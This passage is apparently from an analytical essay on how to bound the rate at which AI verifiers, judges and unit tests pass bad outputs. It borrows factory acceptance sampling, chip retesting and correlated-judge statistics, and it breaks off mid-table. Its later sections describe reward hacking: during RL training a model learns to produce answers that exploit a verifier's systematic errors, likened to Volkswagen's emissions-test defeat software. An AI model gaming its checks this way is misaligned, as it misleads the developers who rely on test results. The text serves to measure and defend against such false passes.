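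When a lot fails, the factory can inspect all of it and replace the bad items. NIST calculates that with the 52-item plan and lots of 10,000, the average share of bad items after inspection never exceeds 3.7%. The average is highest when about 6% of incoming items are bad, because most lots that are much worse fail and get a full inspection. An AI developer could similarly recheck every pass in a batch that fails its audit.

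### What a clean sample proves

Many buyers now set c = 0, meaning they reject the lot if the sample contains even one bad item. SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* reports that the US Department of Defense adopted such plans in 1996 to push producers towards higher quality. It adds that car and drug companies favour them partly for legal protection, because the plans leave no record of a company accepting a lot after finding a bad item in it.

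The arithmetic is simple. If a share E of passes is bad, the chance that n random passes are all good is (1−E)^n. The 95% upper limit is the E at which this chance falls to 5%:

E = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of n passed items finds no escapes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the escape rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With a higher escape rate, the chance of finding no escapes would be below 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n is above 30.

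| Upper limit on the escape rate | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (100 DPM) | 29,956 |

The limit is an upper bound on the escape rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 clean passes, the true rate could be zero, but a verifier with an escape rate of 0.5% would also produce 300 clean passes 22% of the time. Some statisticians use a two-sided interval, as in a note from the University of York. This interval replaces 0.05 with 0.025, which raises the limit after 300 clean passes from 1.0% to 1.2%.

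A zero-defect plan needs the smallest sample for a given limit, but it also rejects many good lots. A verifier needs an escape rate below about 0.017% to have a 95% chance of passing a zero-defect audit of 299 items. A plan that allows up to 3 bad items in 773 gives the same protection against an escape rate of 1%, and a verifier with a rate of 0.18% passes it 95% of the time. The larger audit may be worth the extra work if failing means withdrawing a useful verifier.

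### If the audit finds bad passes

When an audit finds d bad passes, the exact upper limit is the E at which the chance of finding d or fewer is 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to d) [n! / (i!(n−i)!)] E^i (1−E)^(n−i) = 0.05

This is the OC-curve formula solved for the defect rate, and it gives the Clopper–Pearson bound used earlier for judges.

| Bad passes found | Upper limit with 300 audited | Audited passes needed for a 1% limit |
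|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The developer has to choose a row before starting. If the developer audits 299 passes and extends the audit to 473 after finding one bad pass, a verifier with an escape rate of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance, not 5%, of having either no bad passes in 299 or only one in 473. More extensions would raise that chance further.

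Factories that want the option of a second sample build it into the plan. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for lots of 1,000. The first inspects 134 items and accepts the lot if at most 3 are bad. The second starts with 88 items, accepts the lot if at most 1 is bad, and rejects it if 4 or more are. If 2 or 3 are bad, it inspects 88 more and accepts the lot if the total is at most 4. Both plans accept just under 8% of lots in which 5% of the items are bad. When 1% of the items are bad, the two-stage plan averages about 106 inspections, compared with 134 for the first plan.

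ISO's *Acceptance sampling procedures by attributes* (2017) gives (d + 0.7)/(n + 0.4) as the single best estimate, where d is the number of defective items found in a sample of n. The standard covers products that have already passed their final test, so the result is an escape rate. A sample of 400 with no defective items, the smallest total the standard allows for estimating the quality of a series of lots, gives about 1,750 DPM. The 95% upper limit for the same sample is about 7,500 DPM.

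### Evidence from returned units

Factories can also count the bad units that turn up after shipping. According to *Test Economics*, a lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, customers return chips that fail during acceptance testing, system testing or field maintenance. Dividing returns by the number of chips shipped gives a defect level without extra inspection.

The count of returned chips is unreliable, though. It can be too low because customers don't return every failed chip, or too high because handling damages some of the chips they do return. Collecting enough data also takes about a year, and the defect level usually falls during that time. The lecture concludes that estimates from returns are usually too high. But Google returned fewer than 10% of its defective chips, so a maker that counted only those returns would have underestimated its escapes at least tenfold.

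A factory can get a faster estimate by fitting a coverage model to its test results. In the lecture's example, IBM tested 18,466 chips and the model predicted 168 defective parts per million. Confirming that figure by audit would require running a better test on about 17,800 passed chips and finding no defects. The prediction applies only to chips running at the 2.5 megahertz test speed, although parts of this chip were designed for 40 or 50 megahertz.

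The AI counterparts of returned units include user complaints, code changes that developers later undo, and failures in later tests. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after release and found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. Complaints probably miss even more errors than chip returns do. A user notices when a program crashes, but may never notice a plausible wrong answer, especially if they didn't know the right one.

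### Auditing an AI verifier's passes

The sample should come from the passes, because failed outputs provide no information about the escape rate. If 30% of outputs pass, a random sample of 300 outputs contains about 90 passes. If all 90 are good, the upper limit on the escape rate is 3.3%, compared with 1.0% for 300 good passes.

Two recent audits show why the sampling matters. Both report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, but they measured different things:

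- *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tested checking programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decide whether a model's proposed counterexample to a theorem is valid. One of the paper's authors judged 101 accepted outputs and found 2 bad ones. This is an escape rate, with a 95% upper limit of 6.1%.
- *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) used 200 blinded cases, with one expected to be valid and one invalid from each task. The verifier accepted 2 of the invalid ones. This is a β, so the escape rate also depends on how often the model is right.

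Official guidance doesn't yet ask evaluators to sample passes separately. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, but gives no sample size. It also advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs or anomalous outputs. This is a good way to find bugs and false fails, but it can miss false passes, which often look like ordinary successes.

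The guidance recommends using language models to scan transcripts for cheating, and *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using such tools. A targeted search like this may find more false passes per hour than a random audit, but it can't bound the escape rate, because the number it finds depends on where the evaluators looked. Developers who do both should keep the two counts separate.

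#### Hard tasks need their own sample

The escape rate on hard tasks can be higher than the limit for all tasks combined. Suppose 10% of passes are on hard tasks. A random sample of 300 passes contains about 30 of them, and even if all of those are good, the escape rate on hard tasks could still be as high as 9.5%. Someone who uses the model mainly for hard tasks needs to audit about 300 hard passes to get the same limit for those tasks.

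The usual solution is to stratify the audit by dividing the passes by task type and difficulty and sampling each group separately. If the sample sizes match each group's share of the passes, an audit that finds no false passes still supports the overall limit of 3/n. Averaging the groups' separate limits would overstate the overall limit. If 60 passes are audited in each of five equal groups and none are false, each group's limit is 4.9%, but the 300 passes together support a limit of 1.0%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism in this way.

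Related outputs also provide less evidence than independent ones. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn competition mathematics problems into small programs that generate new versions with answers. After automatic checks, experts solved 209 of the new problems themselves and found no errors. If every problem counts separately, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But the problems came from only 149 programs, and a faulty program could cause errors in every problem it generates. Counting each program once raises the limit to 2.0%.

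#### Decide the rules before looking

The International Network's guidance describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their objectives and methods before collecting data, as best practice. Before auditing passes, the developer should settle at least the sample size, how items will be randomly selected, what counts as a bad output, and how to treat cases that the auditor can't decide.

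If an auditor finds 290 of 300 passes good and sets the other 10 aside as too difficult to judge, it would be wrong to report a clean sample of 290, because hard cases are more likely to be bad. If all 10 were bad, the upper limit on the escape rate would be 5.6%.

### Auditors who miss errors

So far, the calculations assume that the auditor recognises every bad pass. If the auditor catches only a share a of them, the audit limits a × E, and the limit on E itself is

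(limit from the audit) / a

If an auditor catches 80% of false passes, finding none in 299 audited items puts the upper limit on the escape rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. Lowering the limit to 1% requires auditing 373 items and finding no false passes.

This correction is small, but it depends on knowing a, which is difficult to measure. The developer could estimate it by planting known false passes among the audited outputs. If the auditor catches 16 of 20, the estimate of a is 80%, but its 95% lower limit is only 60%, and using that lower limit would raise a 1% upper limit on the escape rate to 1.7%. The planted outputs need to be ones that fooled the verifier, because these are probably harder to catch than other bad outputs, so an auditor's general record may overstate a.

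Human labels can contain many such misses. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) rechecked 30 runs from AgentRewardBench that human annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. Some of the disagreement may come from different guidelines. The recheck doesn't give a value for *a* either, because it doesn't show how many failures the annotators caught.

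Auditors also reject good work. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches. But the maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about final details. If an auditor wrongly rejects just 1% of good passes, an audit of 300 good passes will produce about 3 false alarms, and the upper limit on the escape rate will be 2.6%.

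False alarms are easier to fix than misses. A second expert can review the few passes that the auditor rejected, but finding the misses would require re-reviewing everything the auditor accepted. The second expert may wrongly clear some bad passes, though, which lowers a.

### What is a lot when the model keeps changing?

*7 CFR Part 43*, the US Department of Agriculture's regulation on sampling plans, defines a lot as units made under "essentially the same conditions". AI outputs rarely meet this definition for long, because developers replace models and edit prompts, and users bring different tasks. The International Network points out that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so it recommends recording the provider along with the model version and settings.

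Small changes in how a system produces outputs can greatly change the escape rate. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026), models wrote programs to analyse electricity grids, and a program passed if its numerical answer matched a reference. One workflow gave the models selected documentation and targeted help with errors, while the other only asked them to repair their code. Engineers then reviewed cases where the same model had passed the same task under both workflows. They confirmed that the program had done the requested analysis in 88% of cases under the first workflow and 66% under the second, so the escape rates were 12% and 34%.

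Cheng and colleagues found an even larger difference within one project. The experts found no errors in the 209 problems with only the numbers and wording changed. When the language model also made the problems harder, the first audit rejected 24.6% of 2,299 problems that had passed the automatic checks. An upper limit on the escape rate calculated from the first kind of problem would not have held for the second.

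#### Past outputs and future ones

An audit can support a claim about a finished set of passes even if the process that produced them changed partway through. Suppose half of the set came from an old model with no false passes and half from a new model with an escape rate of 2%. A random sample of the whole set estimates its average escape rate, which is 1%. But if the new model writes all future outputs, their escape rate will be 2%.

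A claim about future outputs therefore requires a stable process. ISO allows factories to combine samples from successive lots only if production is in statistical control, and it requires separate figures for each production line. By the same rule, a developer with 30 clean passes from each of ten model versions could claim a limit of only 9.5% for the latest version, rather than the 1% it would get by combining all 300.

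A factory with continuous production can define a lot by time. The plans in SQC Online's *MIL-STD-1916 Calculator (Acceptance on Zero)* use a production interval, such as a shift. An AI developer could audit 20 random passes a day, and 15 days with no false passes found would give an upper limit of 1% on the escape rate. If the model or prompt changes on day 10, the count should start again.

#### One long output can be a lot

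A report written by AI may contain dozens of claims, and an editor may check only some of them. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) treats the report as a lot. If f of its n claims are false and the editor checks b of them at random, the chance of missing every false claim is

[(n−f)! (n−b)!] / [n! (n−f−b)!]

Sampling works well for estimating the share of claims that are false, but poorly for establishing that none are. If 2 of a report's 40 claims are false, a sample of 5 misses both 76% of the time. If 2 of 400 are false, a sample of 5 misses both 97.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an editor has to check 31 of the 40 claims, or 311 of the 400.

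#### Very rare failures

Chip makers talk about tens or hundreds of defective parts per million (DPM). To support a limit of 100 DPM, an AI developer would have to audit 29,956 passed items and find no false passes. At ten minutes per audit, this would take about 5,000 hours, and a limit of 1 DPM would take about 500,000. The model, prompts and tasks would all have to stay the same until the developer had collected enough passes to audit.

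Even with enough time, auditors would need to be extremely accurate. An auditor who wrongly rejects one good pass in a thousand would raise about 30 false alarms in a sample of this size. A developer could audit millions of passes by replacing the human auditor with an automatic check, such as a much larger test suite, but the audit would bound only the rate of errors that this check can detect. If 500 passes per million contain an error that neither the verifier nor the auditor detects, an audit of any size can find no errors.

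## Does a second test reduce false passes?

A second test can raise or lower the false-pass rate β, depending on which items get it. Factories often retest units that failed, because the cause may be trivial, such as a dirty contact, and they can sell the units they recover. But this also gives bad units another chance to pass. Retesting units that passed can catch bad ones the first test missed, but it also rejects more good ones.

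### Retesting failures and retesting passes

Take the earlier tester that passes 95% of good items and 2% of bad ones, and suppose that its errors are independent from one test to the next. If the factory retests each failure until it passes, up to k tries in all, it rejects a bad item only if the item fails every time:

β after k tries = 1 − (1−β)^k

If an item gets five tries and needs to pass only once, a 2% false-pass rate rises to 9.6%. If the factory instead requires an item to pass all k tests, the false-pass rate falls to β^k, but the sensitivity also falls, to s^k. The table shows the effect on 10,000 items, of which 9,000 are good.

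| Rule | Good items rejected | Bad items passed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 450 | 20 |
| Retest failures, up to five tries | 0 | 96 |
| Require two passes out of two | 878 | 0.4 |
| Require two passes out of three | 65 | 1.2 |

The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer false passes and fewer false failures than a single test, but it requires at least twice the testing. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the tests' errors are independent.

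AI developers also retest failures by sending answers that one verifier rejects to a more lenient one. Suppose the lenient LLM judge described earlier reviews the answers that the rule-based checker rejected on MATH-500. The checker passed no wrong answers, so all of them go to the judge, and β rises from 0 to 33.6%. False fails drop from 10.4% to about 1.7% if the two verifiers' errors are unrelated. Requiring answers to pass both verifiers would keep β at 0 but reject about a quarter of the correct answers.

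TinyV, a training system in Gupta and Joshi's survey, runs a small language model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. This second check raised the trained model's scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but the small model's false-positive rate is unreported.

### More tests with looser limits

A chip maker can also change the pass limit along with the number of tests. Yeh and Chen (2023) simulated this in *Multiple Retest Systems for Screening High-Quality Chips* for the chips in the earlier guard-band example, which have a timing limit of 1,165 picoseconds. The tester's error has a standard deviation of 40 picoseconds. A chip must pass every test, but each test's limit is looser than a single test would need for the same escape rate.

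| Tests | Pass limits at 300 DPM (ps) | Chips that pass at 300 DPM | Chips that pass at 10 DPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,082 | 77.8% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 1,124 and 1,126 | 83.5% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 1,142 to 1,148 | 85.6% | 78.2% |
| 4 | 1,155 to 1,159 | 86.8% | 80.0% |

A second test helps because it separates good and bad chips more sharply. A good chip with a true delay of 1,082 picoseconds passes a single test with a 1,082-picosecond limit half the time. With two tests and a limit of about 1,125 picoseconds, it passes both 74% of the time. A bad chip with a true delay of 1,185 picoseconds has about a 0.5% chance of passing under either plan, because it needs one very lucky reading or two moderately lucky ones.

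In Yeh and Chen's cost estimate, three rounds of testing were the most profitable at both quality levels. Each round cost $40 million for 100 million chips a year, sold at $20 each. A fourth round would add only about $23 million in sales at 300 DPM and $36 million at 10 DPM.

Retesting increases the pass rate more when the tester is worse relative to the chips. In *Retesting Schemes That Improve Test Quality and Yield Using a Test Guardband*, chips get faster while the tester does not improve. At 300 DPM, the best scheme raised the share of chips that passed from 71% to 77% for the slowest chips and from 55% to 66% for the fastest. At 10 DPM, the share for the fastest chips rose from under 38% to 52%.

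If the tester reports an actual reading, averaging would work even better. Averaging four independent readings halves the error to 20 picoseconds. By Yeh and Chen's figures, a single test that accurate would pass 89.7% of chips at 300 DPM, compared with 86.8% for four separate pass/fail tests.

These gains disappear if the tester makes the same error every time. Two tests at 1,125 picoseconds would then be no stricter than one, and Yeh and Chen calculate that one test at that limit lets through 2,918 DPM, almost ten times the target. A factory that loosened its limits because it assumed errors were independent would let through more defective parts than if it had kept the original limits and tested once.

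### When the second test repeats the first one's mistake

Suppose two tests have false-pass rates β₁ and β₂, and φ is the correlation between their verdicts on bad items. The probability that a bad item passes both is

β₁β₂ + φ√[β₁(1−β₁)β₂(1−β₂)]

With φ = 0, this is the product of the two rates. For two tests with a β of 2%:

| Correlation φ | Bad items that pass both | Bad items that pass at least one |
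|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 3.76% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 2.98% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, requiring two passes gives a false-pass rate six times as high as it would be if the tests were independent. At 0.5, the second test removes only about half of the false passes. The last column shows that correlation also limits the harm from retesting failures. If a test always gives the same verdict on the same item, repeating it adds no false passes, but it also doesn't recover any good items that failed.

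Repeating a test can catch a false pass caused by random electrical noise, because the noise changes between readings and a borderline chip may well fail next time. It won't catch one caused by a bias, a missing test case or an unlisted fault, because these stay the same from run to run. Repetition sometimes catches intermittent faults, since a defective processor that errs only in certain electrical states may pass nine runs and fail the tenth. To catch an error that repeats, the second test has to differ from the first, for example by using another voltage or other inputs. Its benefit then depends on how much the two tests' coverage overlaps.

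### Resampling until the verifier accepts

AI developers often have a model generate a new answer whenever the verifier rejects one. This looks like retesting failures, but here the item changes and the test stays the same. On a task where each attempt is right with probability q, the accepted answer is wrong with probability

(1−q)β / [qs + (1−q)β]

The escape-rate formula applies to an AI verifier if q, the fraction of answers that are correct, replaces the yield. If the verifier accepts every correct answer (s = 1) and 5% of wrong answers (β = 0.05), about 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong at q = 0.5, and about 83% are wrong at q = 0.01.

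The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. On any single task, a pass on the fiftieth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first. But easy tasks pass early and drop out, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks. Suppose a model has 1,000 tasks, half with q = 0.5 and half with q = 0.01, and stops working on each one when an answer passes:

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of passes that are wrong |
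|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 37 | 13% |
| 10 | 514 | 215 | 29% |
| 100 | 560 | 439 | 44% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the number of passes from 729 to 999, adding 46 right answers and 224 wrong ones. Someone who looked only at the number of passes might think the model had solved nearly everything. If the developer recorded how many attempts each pass took, they could audit the late passes more heavily.

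Stroebl and colleagues set out this limit in 2024, using the HumanEval experiments described earlier. They generated 200 programs per task and replayed them in 1,000 random orders. A model nearly always or almost never solved most tasks. With more attempts, the share of false passes grew steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain. If a false pass does enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero. Programs that falsely passed were also written less well than correct programs. For instance, they followed the requested naming conventions less often.

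Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts:

[qs/A] × [1 − (1−A)^N], where A = qs + (1−q)β

Here A is the chance that one attempt passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the ceiling is qs/A, the share of passes that are right. For a given model and task, only lowering the ratio β/s can raise that ceiling. To cut wrong passes to 5% of all passes at q = 0.01, a verifier with perfect sensitivity would need a β of about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900.

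Iyengar also reanalysed Stroebl and colleagues' programs and found that β itself was higher for stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This counts against the suspicion that tests are especially likely to miss the errors in weak models' programs. The tests catch a larger share of weak models' wrong programs, but these models still have a higher escape rate because they are right so rarely.

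#### Stricter verifiers and hard tasks

If the verifier gives a score, the developer can raise its pass threshold, but this helps only if β falls by a larger factor than s. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of resampling on a given problem depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots s against β at every threshold. It also finds that, for the same amount of computation, resampling until an answer passes beats generating a fixed number of answers and choosing the highest-scoring one.

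A strict threshold makes more sense when the model can try again. Iyengar tested an LLM judge on software patches from SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and the model had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses the settings from a small labelled sample, used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

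Extra attempts help least on hard tasks, yet developers often give those tasks the most. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among tasks and found at least 13 that give the hardest tasks the most repeated attempts. Suppose the developer fixes the number of attempts in advance, and each attempt independently solves a task with probability q. Raising the number of attempts on that task from k to k+1 then adds q(1−q)^k to the expected number of solved tasks, because the extra attempt matters only if the first k fail. This gain is largest at q = 1/(k+1), so when few attempts are available, the best plan gives none to nearly hopeless tasks, even with a perfect verifier.

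Bae then used a related model's past results to decide which task to try next. On the hardest set of problems, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The improvement remained when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it passed 5% of wrong ones.

Using the verifier earlier, to choose which partial solutions to continue, can make results worse. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested this kind of search on two sets of mathematics problems. The search beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but fell behind it when there were many. If the verifier ranks a good line of reasoning too low, the search can drop it before it reaches an answer.

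### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of judges is another way to add tests. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. But real judges tend to be wrong about the same items, so a majority vote usually improves accuracy by less than this.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine frontier models from seven model families. They had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey sampling:

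effective votes = k / [1 + (k−1)φ]

The number of effective votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges have about 2.2 effective votes and five have almost 2. No number of judges with the same correlation could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted 94% for the panel. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying the best judge requires labelled items. When all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Ba and colleagues call this "correlation collapse", in which a shared bias makes the panel look confident.

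The sentence task partly depends on interpretation, which may explain some of the shared errors. But a task comparing paired responses, which had clearer right answers, gave 2.0 effective votes, and the sentences on which at least 80% of people agreed still gave only 2.7. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets.

The obvious remedies did not help much either. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Judges from the same family were only slightly more alike than judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Weighting the votes by accuracy or by estimated error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey had more success with a method that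 models the causes of shared errors, so it is still unclear how much improved aggregation can help.

Asking the same judge again is usually less useful than adding a new one. By Kohli's formula, five runs of a Qwen3 judge that Yang and colleagues tested count as at most 1.05 independent votes. The MiniMax judges' errors were less correlated between runs, at 0.66 to 0.71, so five runs of one count as about 1.3 to 1.4 votes.

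### When more votes let more wrong answers through

A majority vote makes the panel more likely to return the verdict that most of its judges would give. Suppose six of eight judges would pass a wrong answer. One randomly chosen judge passes it 75% of the time, and a majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, passes it about 95% of the time. If only two of the eight would pass it, the vote cuts its chance of passing from 25% to about 5%. The panel's β therefore rises or falls depending on how many wrong answers most of the judges would pass.

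Iyengar found that extra calls raised the share of problems solved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but hardly changed it on MATH-500. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, and going from one call to nine raised β from 50.7% to 53.4% and s from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, the same change cut β by a quarter and raised s by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, the share solved rose by 4.8 points.

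Iyengar's rule is that extra votes lower the ceiling on a task if they multiply β by more than they multiply s. A developer can check this on a labelled sample before paying for nine calls per answer. The developer could also require more than a simple majority, which would lower β, but an answer that every judge wrongly accepts would still pass.

### Which second checks fail differently?

Judges from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges on 400 pairs of responses in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight one was just 0.07.

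| Panel | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five open-weight models | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Adding the open-weight judges to the six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes and improved accuracy a little. But the three-judge panel was the most accurate, despite having the fewest effective votes. The open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and weak judges can make independent errors without adding much information, just as a coin toss would. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges were less accurate and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% correct compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

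A different kind of check seems more promising because it can fail for different reasons. Unit tests don't cover inputs that nobody thought to include. A judge that reads the program may catch those cases but miss an arithmetic error that running the code would expose. *T1* (2025) adds a tool-based check to a learned verifier to filter out wrong solutions. It proves, in a simplified case with two possible answers, that better rejection of wrong answers makes the final choice more likely to be right. In another system from Gupta and Joshi's survey, Lean had to verify a proof of the model's most common answer before that answer counted as correct. For three models, training this way worked about as well as training on the true answers. In one example, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56, respectively.

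Two different kinds of check can still share a mistake. If a model misreads a task and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests will accept the wrong behavior. If an answer checker and a judge use the same faulty reference answer, they will probably make the same errors.

The safest approach is to measure how many bad programs pass both checks. Suppose a developer runs both on 200 known-bad programs. The unit tests pass 40, and the judge passes 60. If the checks were independent, both would pass about 12 of the programs, or 6%. If both actually pass 30, the correlation is about 0.5, and adding the judge lowers β only from 20% to 15%. The developer should also count how many good programs each check rejects, since a judge that removes a quarter of the false passes may not be worth having if it also rejects a tenth of the correct work.

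Running a strong second check on every answer can be expensive. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses one only when a cheap verifier's score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. On mathematics problems, this was nearly as accurate as running the strong check on every answer, and it needed far fewer strong checks. It saved fewer checks on the hardest problems, where the cheap verifier's scores separated right and wrong answers poorly. A wrong answer that gets a very high score from the cheap verifier never reaches the strong check, so the developer should also run the strong check on a random sample of the high-scoring answers.

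## What changes when the tested system adapts to its test?

A factory can measure a tester's false-pass rate and rely on it for months because defects do not adapt to the test. A cracked solder joint gets no harder to detect when the factory starts looking for cracks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model's outputs adapt to the test because the verifier's verdicts determine what the model learns to produce. A false-pass rate measured before training can therefore be badly wrong by the end.

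### Drift and design in factories

Factory production changes too, often through wear. In the earlier ±10 example with no guard band, 95% of items are good. If a worn tool moves the production average halfway to the upper limit, that share drops to 83%, and false passes rise from 1.2% to 3.0% of all items. But β falls from 24% to 18%, because more of the bad items are well outside the limit and easy to catch. Wear doesn't tend to produce the particular defects that the tester misses.

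People who know the test can exploit it on purpose, like the supplier who picks unusually varied parts for a gauge study. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

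Volkswagen's engineers had to know the emissions test to write that software. A model in training needs only the verdicts.

### How a false pass becomes a reward

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
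2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If two of the eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer has −0.58. A false pass gets the same +1.73 as a correct answer. If a false pass is the only pass in the group, its advantage is +2.65, and the model learns to favour a wrong answer over the other seven. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

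### Random errors slow learning

Suppose that the verifier's errors are random, so that s and β are the same whatever the answer contains. The average reward is then the pass rate, p = Ys + (1−Y)β. Compared with that average, the expected rewards are:

good answer: s − p = (1−Y)(s−β)

bad answer: β − p = −Y(s−β)

Both contain s − β, which is Youden's J from the success-rate correction. The difference between the two lines is exactly J. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √[p(1−p)], gives the difference in average advantage:

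advantage of good answers − advantage of bad answers = J/σ

Training makes good answers more likely if J is positive and bad answers more likely if J is negative. At J = 0, it favors neither. Rad and colleagues show that, in a simplified model with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, the success rate Y changes in proportion to (J/σ) × Y²(1−Y)². Under this formula, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and random errors affect only how long training takes to get there. The formula also gives no progress at Y = 0, because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

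Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first try. The table gives this share after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | Bad programs passed (β) | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
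| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. At J = 0.3, differences in σ probably explain why false passes did more harm than false fails, as noted earlier. If the model started with a 12.8% success rate on every problem, J/σ would be 3.0 with a perfect verifier, 1.6 with only false fails and 0.7 with only false passes. When most programs are wrong, false passes add more random variation to the rewards than false fails do, and dividing by the larger σ weakens the signal. By the same formula, false fails do more harm once more than half of the programs are correct. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to a formula for the end of training, but that formula predicts faster progress without false fails, and they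 observed the opposite.

The runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean rewards would eventually lead to the same accuracy. In other studies from Gupta and Joshi's survey, one Qwen model reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 problems after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Many developers also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. With that penalty, the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on J, so longer training would not recover all of the loss.

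### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Many verifier errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some feature of the answer, and a model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, whereas it can't learn to cause a random error.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums with decimal numbers, where an exact checker is easy to write. They added errors to the checker, trained two models for up to 500 steps, then tested the models on new sums with the exact checker.

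| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
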